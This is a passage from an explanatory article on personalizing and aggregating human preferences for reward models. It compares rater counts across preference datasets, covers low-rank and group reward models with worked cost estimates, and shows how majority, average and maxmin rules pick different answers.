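| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
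| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

HH-RLHF has almost three-quarters as many comparisons as Community Alignment, but about one-thirtieth as many raters. A dataset's usefulness for learning how people differ depends more on the number of raters and how often they judge the same items than on the total number of comparisons.

### Learning the preferences of groups and individuals

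Training a separate reward model for every person would take thousands of comparisons from each. Low-rank reward models, such as LoRe, one of the personalization methods that Zhang and colleagues cite, share most of the learning between people. In simple form:

score for person u = w₁(u) × r₁(x, y) + w₂(u) × r₂(x, y) + ...

The functions r₁, r₂ and so on describe common tastes, such as a liking for brevity or warmth, and everyone's comparisons help train them. Only the weights w differ from person to person, so a new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to estimate their own weights.

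A few comparisons per person can be enough. Suppose half of users like brief answers, half like detailed ones, and each picks the kind they like 84% of the time. Assigning people to the kind they chose more often gets 93% of them right after three comparisons and 97% after five. At five comparisons per taste, ten independent tastes would take 50 comparisons per person, which is more than PRISM's median of 19 but fewer than Community Alignment's 67. Even then, the model would get all ten right for only about 72% of people. The calculation assumes that the shared functions already cover the tastes that matter. Someone whose preference never appeared in the original data gets a poor fit however many comparisons they make.

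Group models need more labels per group but none from each new user. If a shared model takes 10,000 comparisons and each of 20 groups adds 500, the total is 20,000, compared with 200,000 for 20 separate models. Galatolo and Beloucif's results on PRISM suggest that 500 per group can be enough. But combining traits multiplies the number of groups. Five countries, two genders, three age bands and four religions make 120 combinations, which would need 60,000 comparisons at 500 each, and people within each combination would still disagree.

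*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Describing the group in the prompt is a cheaper way to adjust an existing reward model's scores, but prompting alone did not overcome these limitations.

### Whether better sampling can settle the conflict

Supporters of wider sampling can argue that it costs little. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £16,000 in total, before fees and the cost of running the models. Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract at about $500,000, many times as much. Many apparent conflicts also disappear once a model can give different people different answers. For example, it can offer religious comfort to one grieving user and secular advice to another, according to what each prefers.

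Critics reply that labels can't help until someone chooses between values. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) argue that developers must decide how to weigh opposing values, each reasonable from its own cultural perspective, before working out how to train a model to follow them. They reject both a single supreme value and the idea that all values are equally acceptable.

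A small example illustrates why perfect data would leave this choice open. Two groups rate three possible answers from 0 to 10, and everyone gets the same answer:

| Answer | Group 1 (60% of people) | Group 2 (40%) | Average | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

A majority vote picks A, the highest average rating picks B, and doing the best for the worst-off group picks C. MaxMin-RLHF, another method that Zhang and colleagues cite, uses a rule like the third. Collecting more labels would make the ratings more precise but wouldn't show which rule is fair. Averaging also assumes that a 6 means the same from one person as from another, and Kirk and colleagues warn that ratings are hard to compare between people.

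Personalization avoids the choice only when an answer mainly affects the person who asked. Kirk and colleagues note that some preferences conflict with other people's interests, and that some, such as wanting chatbots to seem human, may harm the people who hold them. If a landlord asks which of two applicants seems more reliable, a model that has accurately learned the landlord's preferences may reproduce the landlord's prejudice about how an applicant writes.

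Once a developer decides that dialect should not affect such a judgement, applying that rule may require few or no human labels. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the score the models had originally given the standard English version. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when they compared tweets side by side.
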